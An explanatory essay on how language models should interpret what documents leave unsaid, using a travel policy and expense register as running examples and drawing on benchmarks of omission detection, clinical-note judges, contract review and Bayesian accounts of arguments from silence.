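# What a language model should infer from what a document leaves unsaid

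## Three ways to read a silence

Language models often answer questions from documents that a user or a company gives them, such as leases, staff handbooks, patient records and software specifications. Every document leaves most things out. A lease may not mention bicycles in the hallway, and a patient's chart may not mention penicillin. If somebody asks about either, the model has to work out what the omission means. It may mean "no", a rule from somewhere else may supply the answer, or the question may stay open, in which case the model should say that the document doesn't settle it.

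People faced this problem long before language models existed. Judges apply contracts and statutes to cases the drafters never wrote about, and database designers decide what a program should report when a record is missing. Their rules don't all agree, partly because they work with different kinds of documents. A reader can infer something about a person whose name is missing from an airline's passenger list, but not about a person whom a friend's letter doesn't mention.

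A document is silent on a question when it neither states nor entails an answer. A policy that covers meals is not silent about lunch, even if it never uses the word "lunch". Entailment often depends on knowledge so ordinary that readers forget they are using it. In *On What There Is Not*, the philosopher Timothy Tambassi (2025) gives the example of a record that lists John Doe's age as 30. A reader can conclude that Doe is not 28, but only because the reader already knows that nobody has two ages at once. Silence is also relative to the question, since a sentence can answer one question without answering a closely related one.

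### A travel policy and an expense register

Suppose a company's travel policy contains the sentence "The company reimburses train fares, hotel rooms and meals" but nothing about taxis. The company also keeps an expense register with one line for each claim. The register for March has several lines for an employee named Ana, none of them for a taxi. Does the company pay for taxis? Did Ana claim one in March? Neither answer is written down, and a reader might respond in three ways.

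The reader might draw a negative conclusion: the company does not pay for taxis, and Ana claimed none. The inference about Ana is good if the finance department enters every claim in the register, because a taxi claim would then appear there. In a similar example from *Closed World Assumption*, a University of Texas at Austin course note, a company's database contains no employee older than 80, so it is probably safe to conclude that the company has none. The closed-world assumption is the general rule that whatever a record neither states nor implies counts as false. The inference about the policy is shakier. It assumes that whoever listed trains, hotels and meals would have added taxis if the company meant to pay for them. The same reasoning underlies expressio unius, the legal canon that naming some things in a list implies the exclusion of the others. The assumption may be right, but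 people also list the usual cases without meaning to rule out the unusual ones.

The reader might instead look for a default, meaning a rule or standard term from outside the document that answers the question when the document does not. For example, the staff handbook may have a general clause under which the company repays reasonable costs of business travel. That clause would cover a reasonable taxi fare even if the travel policy doesn't mention taxis. Section 2802 of the California Labor Code (2023) requires employers to cover all necessary expenditures that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs. For travel on US government business, the rule on *Reimbursable miscellaneous expenses* (2026) in the Code of Federal Regulations covers costs that are necessary, in the government's interest and outside every other specific allowance, provided the agency authorizes or approves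 them. Neither rule covers every taxi, since somebody still has to judge whether the ride was necessary or get it approved, but either gives an employee much more to go on than the travel policy alone.

Defaults help less with the question about Ana, because a standing rule can settle what a company owes its staff but rarely what a particular person did in March.

The remaining possibility is that the silence is a gap, and the document leaves the question open. If there is no general clause on reasonable expenses, no applicable law, and no sign of whether the author meant the list to be exhaustive, then the correct answer to "Does the company pay for taxis?" is that the policy doesn't settle it and somebody should ask the finance department. The register can have gaps too. If managers keep some claims in a separate file and enter them months later, a missing line in March is weak evidence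 about what Ana claimed.

The text alone seldom shows which reading is right, because authors leave things out for many reasons. Tambassi lists several: the matter may lie outside what the document is meant to represent, or the author may not have known it, may have thought it unimportant, or may have omitted it on purpose. The writer of the travel policy may have excluded taxis after a long argument about costs, or may have worked in a town where nobody needed them.

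In Tambassi's main example, the answer to a question depends on the reader's rule for handling missing information. A short data file lists the first three finishers of the 2024 Japanese Grand Prix and nothing about fifth place. Asked whether Lando Norris finished fifth, a reader who treats everything absent from the file as false answers "no", one who treats it as unknown answers "unknown", and one who fills the gap with facts about the actual world answers "yes". The file contains no instruction to prefer any of these answers. Norris did finish fifth, so only "no" is plainly wrong about the race, and the mistake comes from treating a list of three finishers as a list of all the drivers.

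The register doesn't show whether Ana took a taxi in March, even if the finance department never misses a claim. She may have taken one and paid for it herself, perhaps because she had read the travel policy and assumed the company wouldn't pay. The missing line supports the conclusion that she claimed no taxi, but a model should not infer from this that she took none.

### What silence is not

Explicit negation is easy to confuse with silence, since a hurried reader may take either as a "no". The University of Minnesota publishes a list of travel expenses with a column for whether the university pays, and the entry for in-flight movies is "No". A reader doesn't need to infer anything here, because somebody considered the question and wrote down the answer. An explicit "no" also overrides a company's own fallback clause, which could apply if the document were silent.

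*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a set of test questions about missing information, strictly separates statements that are expressly denied in a record from those that are merely missing from it. A denied statement is false whether or not the reader assumes the record is complete, while a missing one is false only under that assumption and otherwise unknown.

Medical records show why the difference can matter a lot. In the health-record software that Oracle documents, "no known allergies" has its own predefined code, and the system returns an empty result if nobody asked the patient. A reader who takes that empty result to mean "no allergies" has mistaken missing information for a medical finding.

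Vagueness is a different problem, because a vague document does address the question, but in imprecise terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the usual mark of a vague term as having borderline cases, things to which the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Travel policies contain many such terms. Under the University of Wisconsin System's *Policy Highlights*, the university pays reasonable and necessary taxi charges when other modes of travel are not available or practical. People will disagree about whether a bus is practical if it leaves in fifty minutes and it is raining. But the policy does address taxis, and a model that reported "the policy does not address taxis" would be misreading it, before any question of inference came up.

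A word or sentence is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. If the company's policy instead read "The company reimburses train fares and hotel rooms booked in advance," it could mean that Ana must book both the train and the hotel in advance, or only the hotel. Either meaning would settle whether the company reimburses a train ticket she buys on the platform, so the difficulty is choosing between them. When the policy is silent on a question, no possible meaning of its wording answers it.

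A term can be clear and still leave a detail unspecified, which is better treated as silence about that detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "aunt" is not ambiguous between a mother's sister and a father's sister. It has one meaning, which doesn't specify the side of the family. "Train fares" likewise doesn't specify the class of travel, so the company's policy establishes that the company pays for trains but is silent on whether it pays for first class. The Wisconsin policy fills this gap by requiring coach, except for a small sleeping compartment on overnight journeys.

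### Two ways of getting it wrong

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) names two errors a reader can make in interpreting a silence. Over-closure is answering "no" when the silence does not justify that answer, and under-closure is answering "unknown" when the silence supports a "no".

Suppose Ana is due to arrive at an unfamiliar station at eleven at night, and she asks the company's assistant whether she can take a taxi to the hotel. The assistant finds trains, hotels and meals in the policy but no taxis, and replies that the company does not reimburse them. If the handbook has the clause on reasonable expenses, or if Ana works in California and the ride is a necessary cost of doing her job, she is entitled to reimbursement but pays for the taxi herself because the assistant told her otherwise. This error is nasty because it leaves so little trace. Ana files no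 claim, so the register still shows no taxi claims, and anyone who later consults it may decide that the staff never need taxis.

Under-closure looks more responsible, and the harm it does is less dramatic. Suppose an auditor asks the assistant whether Ana claimed a taxi in March. The finance department enters every claim in a register, and the assistant has the whole register, but it replies that the register contains no information about taxis and suggests asking Ana. The auditor writes to Ana, who searches her receipts to confirm what the register already showed. This is a nuisance when it happens with one employee, but it makes the assistant useless for an audit of four hundred.

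The error does more harm when a model takes actions as well as answering questions. Belardinelli and colleagues describe a request to put a piece of software into service. The record shows that the software passed its tests but contains no entry for approval. If the record of approvals is complete, the software has not been approved and the model should refuse. Asking for more information would delay a decision it could already make. If the record is incomplete, the model should ask. Because the visible facts are the same in both cases, neither a general habit of caution nor a general habit of decisiveness can fix the error.

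Neither term quite fits a model that overlooks a default. If a default in the handbook entitles Ana to her taxi and the assistant tells her "unknown", it has stopped looking too early. It has not under-closed, because the silence never supported a "no". For Ana, "unknown" is at least better than a false "no", since she still has a reason to ask somebody.

### Excerpts and documents

So far the assistant has had the complete policy and the complete register. Often it doesn't have the complete document, and the user may not know that.

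A language model answers from what it learned in training and from the text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the window as a kind of working memory that holds all the text the model can refer to while it produces a response. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The largest windows for Anthropic's Claude models now hold a million tokens, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. A travel policy and a month of expense claims fit easily, but twenty years of claims from a large company may not.

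When a document is short enough, the software can put all of it into the model's context window. When it is too long, the software can cut it off. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the software includes the text of a single long file from the beginning up to a limit, and the model can reach the rest only through a search. The model may also neglect the later pages of a document. According to Microsoft's *How reference and document lengths affect Copilot responses*, Copilot will on some tasks concentrate on the beginning and ignore what comes after.

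The other common solution is retrieval. Software splits the documents into passages in advance, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning or wording and places only those in the window. The user may not notice when the software switches from whole files to passages. Anthropic's *What are projects?* explains that on the company's paid plans, the software turns retrieval on automatically once the files in a shared workspace approach the window's limit. If a colleague uploads more files, a question that drew on the entire policy on Monday may draw on only a few excerpts on Tuesday.

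An excerpt that doesn't mention taxis shows only that those lines don't mention them; the rest of the policy still might. Suppose the policy is sixty pages long. The sentence about trains, hotels and meals is on page 4, and page 41, under a heading about late arrivals, has the line "After 10 p.m. the same applies to the ride from the station." That line contains neither "taxi" nor "reimburse", so once the software has separated it from its heading and from page 4, a search for taxi reimbursement could easily miss it. Anthropic illustrates the same weakness with a passage reporting that "the company's revenue grew by 3%", which on its own doesn't identify the company or the quarter.

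Excerpting harms the register even more than the policy. The register's silence supported a "no" only because every claim had a line. Twenty lines picked out by a search don't cover every claim, however well the search works. Min and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. They imagine two readers who see exactly the same titles, none containing the phrase. The reader who has the official index of the whole conference can answer "no", but the reader who has the top twenty results of a keyword search cannot.

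One of OpenAI's sample instructions for an assistant that answers from an attached document tells it to reply "No information found" whenever it cannot find the answer there. This works well for an assistant that has only excerpts, because it reports the result of its search without claiming anything about the pages the search didn't return. But if an assistant has the complete register, and the register lists no taxi claim by Ana in March, the same instruction always produces under-closure, because the assistant replies that it found no information when it could have answered that she made no such claim.

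## Noticing that something is missing

An assistant that reports "the policy doesn't mention taxis" can be wrong even when all sixty pages are in its context window. It may have missed a line on page 41 about the ride from the station. Someone has to check that the document really omits a subject before asking what the omission means.

A model can overlook an omission. For example, it may read a patient's note, find every sentence accurate, and not notice that the penicillin allergy has been left out. It can also report an omission where there is none, as when it tells a user that a policy doesn't mention taxis when it does. A model that rarely makes one of these errors may still make the other constantly.

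### Finding deleted lines

The simplest way to test for overlooked omissions is to give a model a complete text and a copy with pieces cut out, then ask what is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) built 4,302 of these tests for *AbsenceBench*, using poems, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. They deleted about a tenth of the lines or numbers and asked the model to list exactly what was missing. For the poems, the prompt described a student who had recited from memory and might have skipped some lines. The average prompt, which included both copies, was about 5,000 tokens long, a small fraction of a modern context window.

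They scored the answers with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of reported lines that were really missing) with recall (the share of missing lines that the model reported). Recall alone would not be enough, because a model could get 100% by copying out the whole poem.

The paper's headline score is 69.6%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extra reasoning switched on, although its full results put Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly higher, at 71.2%. Scores varied widely by kind of text. Claude scored 96.0% on numbers, 72.7% on poems and 40.0% on pull requests, though a simple program that compares the two copies would have solved every test. When Fu and colleagues inserted stray lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, the three models they tried found nearly all of them in the poems and most of them in the pull requests. The same models scored on average 56.9% lower on omissions.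 Oddly, they did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers guess that a model can keep reciting through a long gap but is repeatedly interrupted by many short ones.

These scores are now out of date. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) reran the test on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, while trying out a standard format for describing machine-learning evaluations. Coding agents rebuilt the test twice, once from the original paper and once from a structured summary of it. A first attempt went badly, but after the team split the work into smaller chunks and added automatic checks, the model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers in both versions.

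On pull requests, the model still scored only 44.7% with a prompt that told it to consider just the changed lines of code, and 23.4% with one that asked about omissions in general. It now found almost all of the deleted lines, with recall of 99.9% and 92.6%, but it also reported many lines that weren't missing. It listed 13 lines on average with the first prompt and 26 with the second, when fewer than four were missing.

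Nobody seems to have published AbsenceBench scores for a model released in 2026, so it isn't safe to assume that current models struggle to find deleted lines of verse, especially since many can write and run a program to compare the two versions.

### Is attention to blame?

Fu and colleagues suggested that the trouble comes from the transformer architecture, which nearly all language models use. To produce each token, a transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which compares the current position with earlier positions in its window and draws information mainly from those that match best. A deleted line has no position in the edited copy, so attention cannot match it.

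To test this, the researchers marked each cut with the words "missing line". Without extra reasoning, scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of ten underscores also helped, though less.

The attention explanation predicts this, but so does almost any other, because the markers show how many lines are gone and where each one was. A human proofreader would also work faster with such marks. The prompt also includes the complete copy, so the missing line is still in the context window. A model can attend to it, look for its match in the edited copy and find none. That comparison may be hard to do reliably across hundreds of lines, but nothing about attention rules it out.

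The pattern of scores also fits the attention-based explanation poorly. A deleted number leaves no more trace than a deleted line of code, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extra reasoning scored 91.4% on numbers and 35.7% on pull requests. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored almost perfectly on poems, and there is no public sign that Anthropic had stopped using the transformer architecture. If attention imposed a hard limit, the next generation of the model should still have had it.

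A direct test would measure a model's attention while it fails to notice an omission. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes such a test for a different weakness, the failure of small models to count repeated words. The researchers tested whether identical words make attention collapse onto a few positions. They ruled this out because, in the five models they measured, attention spread almost equally widely over the word list whether the models failed or succeeded. Their result doesn't refute the account of omissions, but it shows that a plausible explanation based on attention can turn out to be wrong when tested. Fu and colleagues took no such measurements. Their account is consistent with the data but far from established, and in the body of their paper they call it an initial hypothesis.

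### Omissions in clinical notes

Readers seldom have a complete copy of a document to compare against. For example, many clinics now use AI scribes, which draft the doctor's note from a recording of the consultation. The usual check on a scribe is a second model, called a judge, which reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. But the judge can't use the transcript as a complete version of the note, because it includes much conversation that a good note leaves out on purpose.

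In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice when something important is missing. They did the study at Composo, a company that builds commercial evaluation tools, and they recommend a method they designed. They have released the test notes, prompts and judgements.

The team needed clinical notes with a known omission. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as the reference, because all 98 that they audited differed materially from the transcripts of the consultations. So they started from the transcripts, which came from simulated consultations. For each one, a model that saw only the transcript listed the facts a complete note should contain, and three further model calls checked the list. The team used the list to correct the existing note, then copied the corrected note and planted a single error in the copy. This gave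 500 pairs. The error is a removed fact in 298 of them and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes repeat themselves, and about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the team tried to remove every trace of a fact, the models that checked the results rejected 44% of the attempts, mostly because the fact remained somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

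The researchers then tried eight versions of a judge, which differed in whether the prompt asked about accuracy alone or also about completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.50. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs showed the same gap on another company's model.

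In 57 of the 293 omission pairs that the team used for its main results, the fact still appears in full elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading. Such a note is only badly organised, so a judge that passes it has arguably made no mistake. But even on the pairs where the fact was missing completely, the best of the eight judges still reached only 0.69.

In practice, a judge must assess each note without a complete version to compare it with. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of those without one, so its flags barely helped to tell the two apart.

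Rewording the prompt mostly changed how often the judges flagged notes. One judge, when asked only about accuracy, flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the clean ones. When the prompt also asked about completeness, those figures rose to 40.3% and 31.8%, but the judge didn't get much better at telling the two kinds of note apart. Fox and colleagues also tried deleting the words "omissions are NOT errors" from the prompt that Composo used in its own product, which didn't help. An explicit instruction to report omissions helped a little, but discrimination still reached only 0.56. An automatic search for a better version of the strongest judge's prompt gained 0.004 on unseen consultations, well within the noise.

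Fox and colleagues argue that the problem is the question. If a note contains an invented symptom, the judge can look for that symptom in the transcript. If a symptom is missing, neither the note nor the question "is anything missing?" names it, so the judge doesn't know what to look for. They also write that AbsenceBench confirmed the attention explanation, which is more than that paper claims, but their point about the question holds whatever happens inside the model.

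This may not be the full explanation, however, since human reviewers face the same question. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The evidence is thin because the task was different, but it suggests that models have some difficulty with omissions that people don't share.

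### From an open question to a checklist

The team got better results by splitting the question into two steps. One model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that matter, about 39 per consultation. A model then checks the note for each fact and marks it present or absent. On 131 held-out omission pairs, discrimination rose to 0.79. The best of the eight ordinary judges scored between 0.53 and 0.65 on the same pairs, depending on the run.

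The list alone accounts for only part of this gain. When the researchers added a similar list to an ordinary judge's prompt but still asked for a single overall score, discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. They attribute about a third of the total gain to the list and the rest to asking for a separate verdict on each fact. Extra reasoning also helped, but a judge with both the list and plenty of room to reason reached only 0.70.

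The test may favour the method, because the team built its notes by listing facts from transcripts, and the method finds omissions the same way. Fox and colleagues reply that a much cruder method, with its own prompts and a different model extracting the facts, did just as well on the same pairs. This addresses the concern about shared prompts and models, but the cruder method also lists facts from the transcript. A set of omissions identified by outside clinicians would be a better test, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have one.

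The recovery is also partial. A rule that flagged a note whenever a critical fact was absent caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A version that used only one prompt, which told the model to make the list and then check it, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. On real notes from commercial scribes, the same settings caught more omissions but flagged 22.4% and 44.2%, respectively, of the notes that an earlier review had passed. Some of those notes may have had faults that the review missed, so the true false-alarm rates could be lower.

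The same procedure works for other documents. Suppose Ana's employer drafts a new travel policy and asks a model whether anything is missing. The draft doesn't show what it lacks, so the model has to get its expectations from somewhere else, such as last year's policy or the claims that employees actually made. It can use these to list what the policy might cover, such as trains, hotels, meals, taxis, parking and visas. It can then turn each item into a question, such as "Which sentence covers parking?", and look for that sentence and quote it. If it finds no sentence about parking, it can report that specific omission, and a colleague can check it.

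To check whether something is missing, a model needs a list, explicit or implied, of what should be there. In AbsenceBench, the complete copy was that list. When Ana asks whether she can take a taxi, her question is a list with one item, so the model can search for it immediately. This makes her question much easier to answer than her employer's.

The results can be no better than the list. The model will miss the policy's silence on visas if they aren't on the list, and it will flag things that never belonged in the document if the list is too long. The crude recipe listed about 62 facts per consultation, many of which no doctor would write down, and it flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. Even when the model correctly finds that the policy doesn't mention parking, the meaning of that omission depends on whether the policy was supposed to be complete on such matters.

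### Reporting a silence that isn't there

Each item on a checklist also gives the model a chance to answer "absent" by mistake. Contract review is a good place to measure this, because lawyers already work from lists. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models the full text of 102 commercial contracts and asked about 41 types of clause, such as whether one party must carry insurance or whether the contract caps liability. The model had to quote the relevant sentences or reply "no related clause". That was the correct answer to about 70% of the questions. It was wrong when law students working under experienced lawyers had marked a relevant clause in the contract.

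The table gives results from Liu and colleagues for some of the models. A model's F1 score here also falls when it quotes a clause where none exists or quotes only part of the right one.

| Model | False "no related clause" answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 1.1% | 0.497 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 0.523 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 0.641 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.2% | 0.644 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 0.188 |
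| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5% | 0.391 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.4% | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 0.392 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 0.530 |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed to 4 bits | 30.6% | 0.475 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the ones with the worst rates are small. Small models still matter here because law firms that must keep client documents confidential may prefer a model that runs on their own computers. Turning on step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate for every Qwen3 model, from 24.8% to 11.0% for Qwen3 8B. Liu and colleagues call the habit "laziness" and also mention low confidence as a possible cause, but the rates can't distinguish between the two.

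Gemma 3 4B never gave a false "no related clause" answer, but its F1 score was only 0.188. It apparently quoted something in answer to almost every question, whether or not the contract contained a relevant clause. A low rate of false "no related clause" answers is useful only if the model can also recognise when a clause is missing.

Models also fail in both directions on another set of altered contracts. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) cite a dispute over a contract that left out a waiver of consequential damages. The law's default rule therefore applied, and one party became liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee. The team used a language model to plant flaws, including omissions, ambiguities and contradictions, in over 7,500 contracts. In one task, they gave four models the original contract and a possibly altered version, and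 asked whether there were any discrepancies.

For some models, the hardest omissions to detect were those that put contracts from the ContractNLI collection in conflict with the law. Llama 3.3 70B flagged only 14.5% of these altered contracts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 91.6%, but its other scores imply that it also flagged around nine in ten of the unaltered ones, so its answers barely distinguished the two. Omissions were not consistently harder to detect than the other flaws, however. The absolute scores also call for some caution because language models planted and screened the flaws, and the people who then checked a quarter of them were language-technology researchers rather than lawyers.

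It is harder to catch a model wrongly saying that a document omits something than wrongly saying that it includes something. If a model claims that a contract caps liability, it can quote the clause for a lawyer to check in seconds, but the lawyer has to read the contract to check a claim that there is no such clause. Fox and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second search to the fuller version of their method. Whenever the first check marks a fact as absent, the model searches the note again, and it must quote the note if it now finds the fact there.

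## When absence of a statement is evidence that it is false

Suppose the assistant has searched the whole expense register twice, and the register contains no taxi claim by Ana in March. Whether the assistant should conclude that she made none depends on how claims get into the register and how often a claim fails to get there.

Historians call it an argument from silence when someone concludes that an event didn't happen because a source doesn't mention it. This is a type of argument from ignorance, which philosophers have distrusted since John Locke wrote about it in 1690. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give a typical bad example, which is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But they also point out that people happily accept that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. That is a good argument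 if somebody has tested the drug properly.

The philosopher Douglas Walton defended some arguments from absent evidence with the example of a railway timetable. If the timetable lists the stops for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle and Hatfield isn't among them, a passenger can conclude that the train doesn't stop there. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) sets out the form that Walton gave such arguments: I have no evidence that the claim is true; if it were true, I would have such evidence; so it is false. The logic is valid, so any dispute has to be about the second premise. That premise is nearly certain for a stop in a timetable but indefensible for ghosts, because nobody has a reliable way of detecting one.

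### From the event to the reader

In *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, Milstead divides this condition into three questions taken from the philosopher Timothy McGrew: whether the author would have noticed the event if it had happened, whether the author would then have recorded it, and whether the record would have survived and reached the reader. The argument works only if the answer to all three is yes. In Ana's case, the finance department would have to receive her claim and enter it in the register, and the entry would have to appear in the copy that the assistant reads.

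An author may fail to notice even things that happen nearby. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, imagines Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. Jim overhears a colleague say that the police keep stopping Black drivers in his neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. Jim doesn't believe it because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it, but the colleague is right. Bayruns García argues that racial prejudice makes news organisations less likely to uncover such treatment, partly because people give less credence to those who describe it. The same newspaper might report every baseball trade within hours, so its general reputation for reliability doesn't show that it would have reported the stops. Similarly, a personnel file with no complaints about a manager is weak evidence of good conduct if the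 staff are afraid to complain.

An author may also know something and have no reason to write it down. A post on Econlib compares two omissions in an exam. A student who leaves a question blank probably doesn't know the answer, because writing it would have earned marks. But nobody concludes that a student has never heard of Tolstoy because their maths exam doesn't mention him. News is often selective in this way. A writer in the Illinois Times told a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen a lot in two decades, and the friend denied it because he thought he would have heard. Poverty had in fact fallen, but the change had received relatively little coverage.

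Milstead's main example comes from a Victorian dispute about the Gospels. Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's work is lost, so Cassels relied on Eusebius, a later church historian who had read it and doesn't report that Papias mentioned either Gospel. J. B. Lightfoot replied that Eusebius was collecting evidence about disputed books and saw no need to note every time an early writer quoted a Gospel that the whole church accepted. If Lightfoot was right, Eusebius would have said nothing even if Papias had quoted John often.

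Finally, a record may never reach the reader. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, gives the example of coelacanths, fish that disappear from the fossil record 66 million years ago. Scientists thought they were extinct until living ones turned up in the twentieth century. Similarly, a search tool that returns only excerpts can make a statement seem absent from a document that contains it.

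Wallach argues that archaeologists are often better placed than palaeontologists. In the early 1930s, excavators at Et-Tell, the supposed site of the biblical city of Ai, found remains from before and after the Middle and Late Bronze Ages but almost nothing from those periods. Many scholars concluded that the conquest described in the Book of Joshua had not happened there. The inference is strong because people who live in a town leave a lot of durable rubbish, and a large excavation is likely to find some of it. Archaeologists eventually dismissed the few pieces of pottery that seemed to fill the gap as out of context.

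### How much a silence counts

These steps are matters of degree, so the useful question is how far a silence should move the reader. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

odds that the claim is true, given the silence = odds beforehand × (probability of silence if the claim is true ÷ probability of silence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Silence is evidence against a claim when this ratio is below 1, meaning that the silence is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The lower the ratio, the stronger the evidence. If the ratio is exactly 1, the silence is not evidence either way.

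Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that Ana claimed a taxi in March, which is odds of 3 to 7, and then finds no such claim in the register. Assume nobody enters imaginary claims, so the register would never show one if she made none. If the finance department has entered 95% of all claims by the time the auditor looks, a real claim would be missing only 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.05, the odds fall to 0.15 to 7, and the chance that she claimed a taxi is now about 2%. But if managers submit their paperwork late and only 20% of claims have reached the register, the ratio is 0.8, the odds fall to 2.4 to 7, and the same missing entry still leaves a chance of about 26%.

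| Chance that a real claim would appear | Chance she made one, starting from 30% | Chance she made one, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 17% |
| 80% | 8% | 44% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% |
| 20% | 26% | 76% |
| 0% | 30% | 80% |

The right-hand column is for an auditor who has other evidence, such as a colleague who remembers Ana filling in the form. In that case, even a fairly complete register leaves real doubt.

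Stephens uses the same mathematics against the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If tracks around a cabin are more likely when there is a bear nearby than when there isn't, then untouched snow makes a bear less likely. This holds only if the person has actually looked, since someone who stays indoors will see no tracks whatever the bear does, and only if they take account of what else they know. If a friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is equally likely with or without a bear. The argument also doesn't establish how much less likely a bear becomes, and the difference may be tiny. Wallach describes an analysis of gaps in the fossil record by the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009), who found that a missing intermediate form is evidence that two species have separate ancestors, but only very weak evidence.

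Multiplying the probabilities for McGrew's three questions gives an estimate of the chance of a mention. Milstead's examples start from an even chance that the event happened. If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, the chance of a mention is 73%, and silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, silence raises it only to 59%. The product is a minimum, since the fact might also have reached the reader by another route.

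Cassels needed six steps, because Papias had to notice, record and transmit the fact, and then Eusebius had to do the same. If each step has a probability of 0.95, the silence is still quite persuasive and again raises the probability that the claim is false to 79%. At 0.6 per step, that probability is only about 51%, so the argument has almost no force. A model that reads a summary of an inspection report depends on a similar chain, because the inspector had to notice the fault and write it down, and whoever wrote the summary had to notice it in the report and keep it.

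The examples so far assume that a source never reports things that didn't happen, but real sources sometimes do. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, mention that *Der Spiegel* accidentally published an obituary of the elder George Bush in 2012, while he was alive. Occasional mistakes like this hardly affect the inference. But if a source often reports false claims, it is less likely to leave a false claim out, so its silence is weaker evidence that the claim is false.

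A more serious objection is that nobody knows the right numbers. The philosopher John Lange argued in 1966 that a historical event may be the only one of its kind, so there is no record of how often historians mention such events. Milstead suggests trying the highest and lowest plausible values instead. For Ana's claim, a 50% chance of an entry would leave an 18% probability that she made it, and a 95% chance would leave 2%. That range may be precise enough for an auditor deciding whether to write to her, but not for one deciding whether to accuse her of lying.

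In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that the probabilistic account doesn't fit the practice of scientists who study the distant past, who appeal to missing evidence even when they had little expectation of finding any. Brewer thinks this is reasonable because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. That seems a good defence of using missing evidence to decide what to investigate next. When a document omits something it was unlikely to mention anyway, a model could sensibly check another file, but the omission wouldn't justify answering "no".

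### "I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied the everyday version of the argument, in which people rely on the news. Bayruns García gives the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears someone say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because she would have heard about it by now if it were true.

Goldberg lists five conditions for such a belief to be reliable enough to count as knowledge. Some source must tend to report on such matters, and it must reliably uncover and publish them. Enough time must have passed for it to do so. Victoria must not have come across a report, and she must be in a position to come across one if it existed. If her internet connection has been down since morning, the lack of a report in her news feed is very weak evidence.

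An expense register printed on 2 April may be a poor guide to claims from the last week of March, but the same register printed in June would be a good one. An assistant that knows only that the file is called "March expenses" can't tell which copy it has. It needs to know when the copy was printed and roughly how long claims take to arrive.

Goldberg separately asks when a person is justified in drawing the conclusion. Victoria doesn't have to check all five conditions, but she must be sensitive to whether her sources cover the subject reliably and promptly. In Bayruns García's example, Jim lacks this sensitivity. He trusts his newspaper about the police as much as Victoria trusts hers about a war, but the prejudice that keeps the stories out of the paper also keeps him from noticing that they are missing. A model that treats a statement's absence from any file as evidence that it is false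 has the same fault, even when its answers happen to be correct.

### How people weigh missing evidence

Psychologists have tested whether people reason in roughly this way. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) reports the first such experiment, in which participants judged how convincing the arguments in short dialogues were. The claim "this drug has no side effects" convinced them more when fifty studies had found none than when only one had. They were also more easily convinced when the listener in the dialogue already leaned towards the conclusion, and they generally gave more weight to evidence that something had been found than to evidence that it hadn't.

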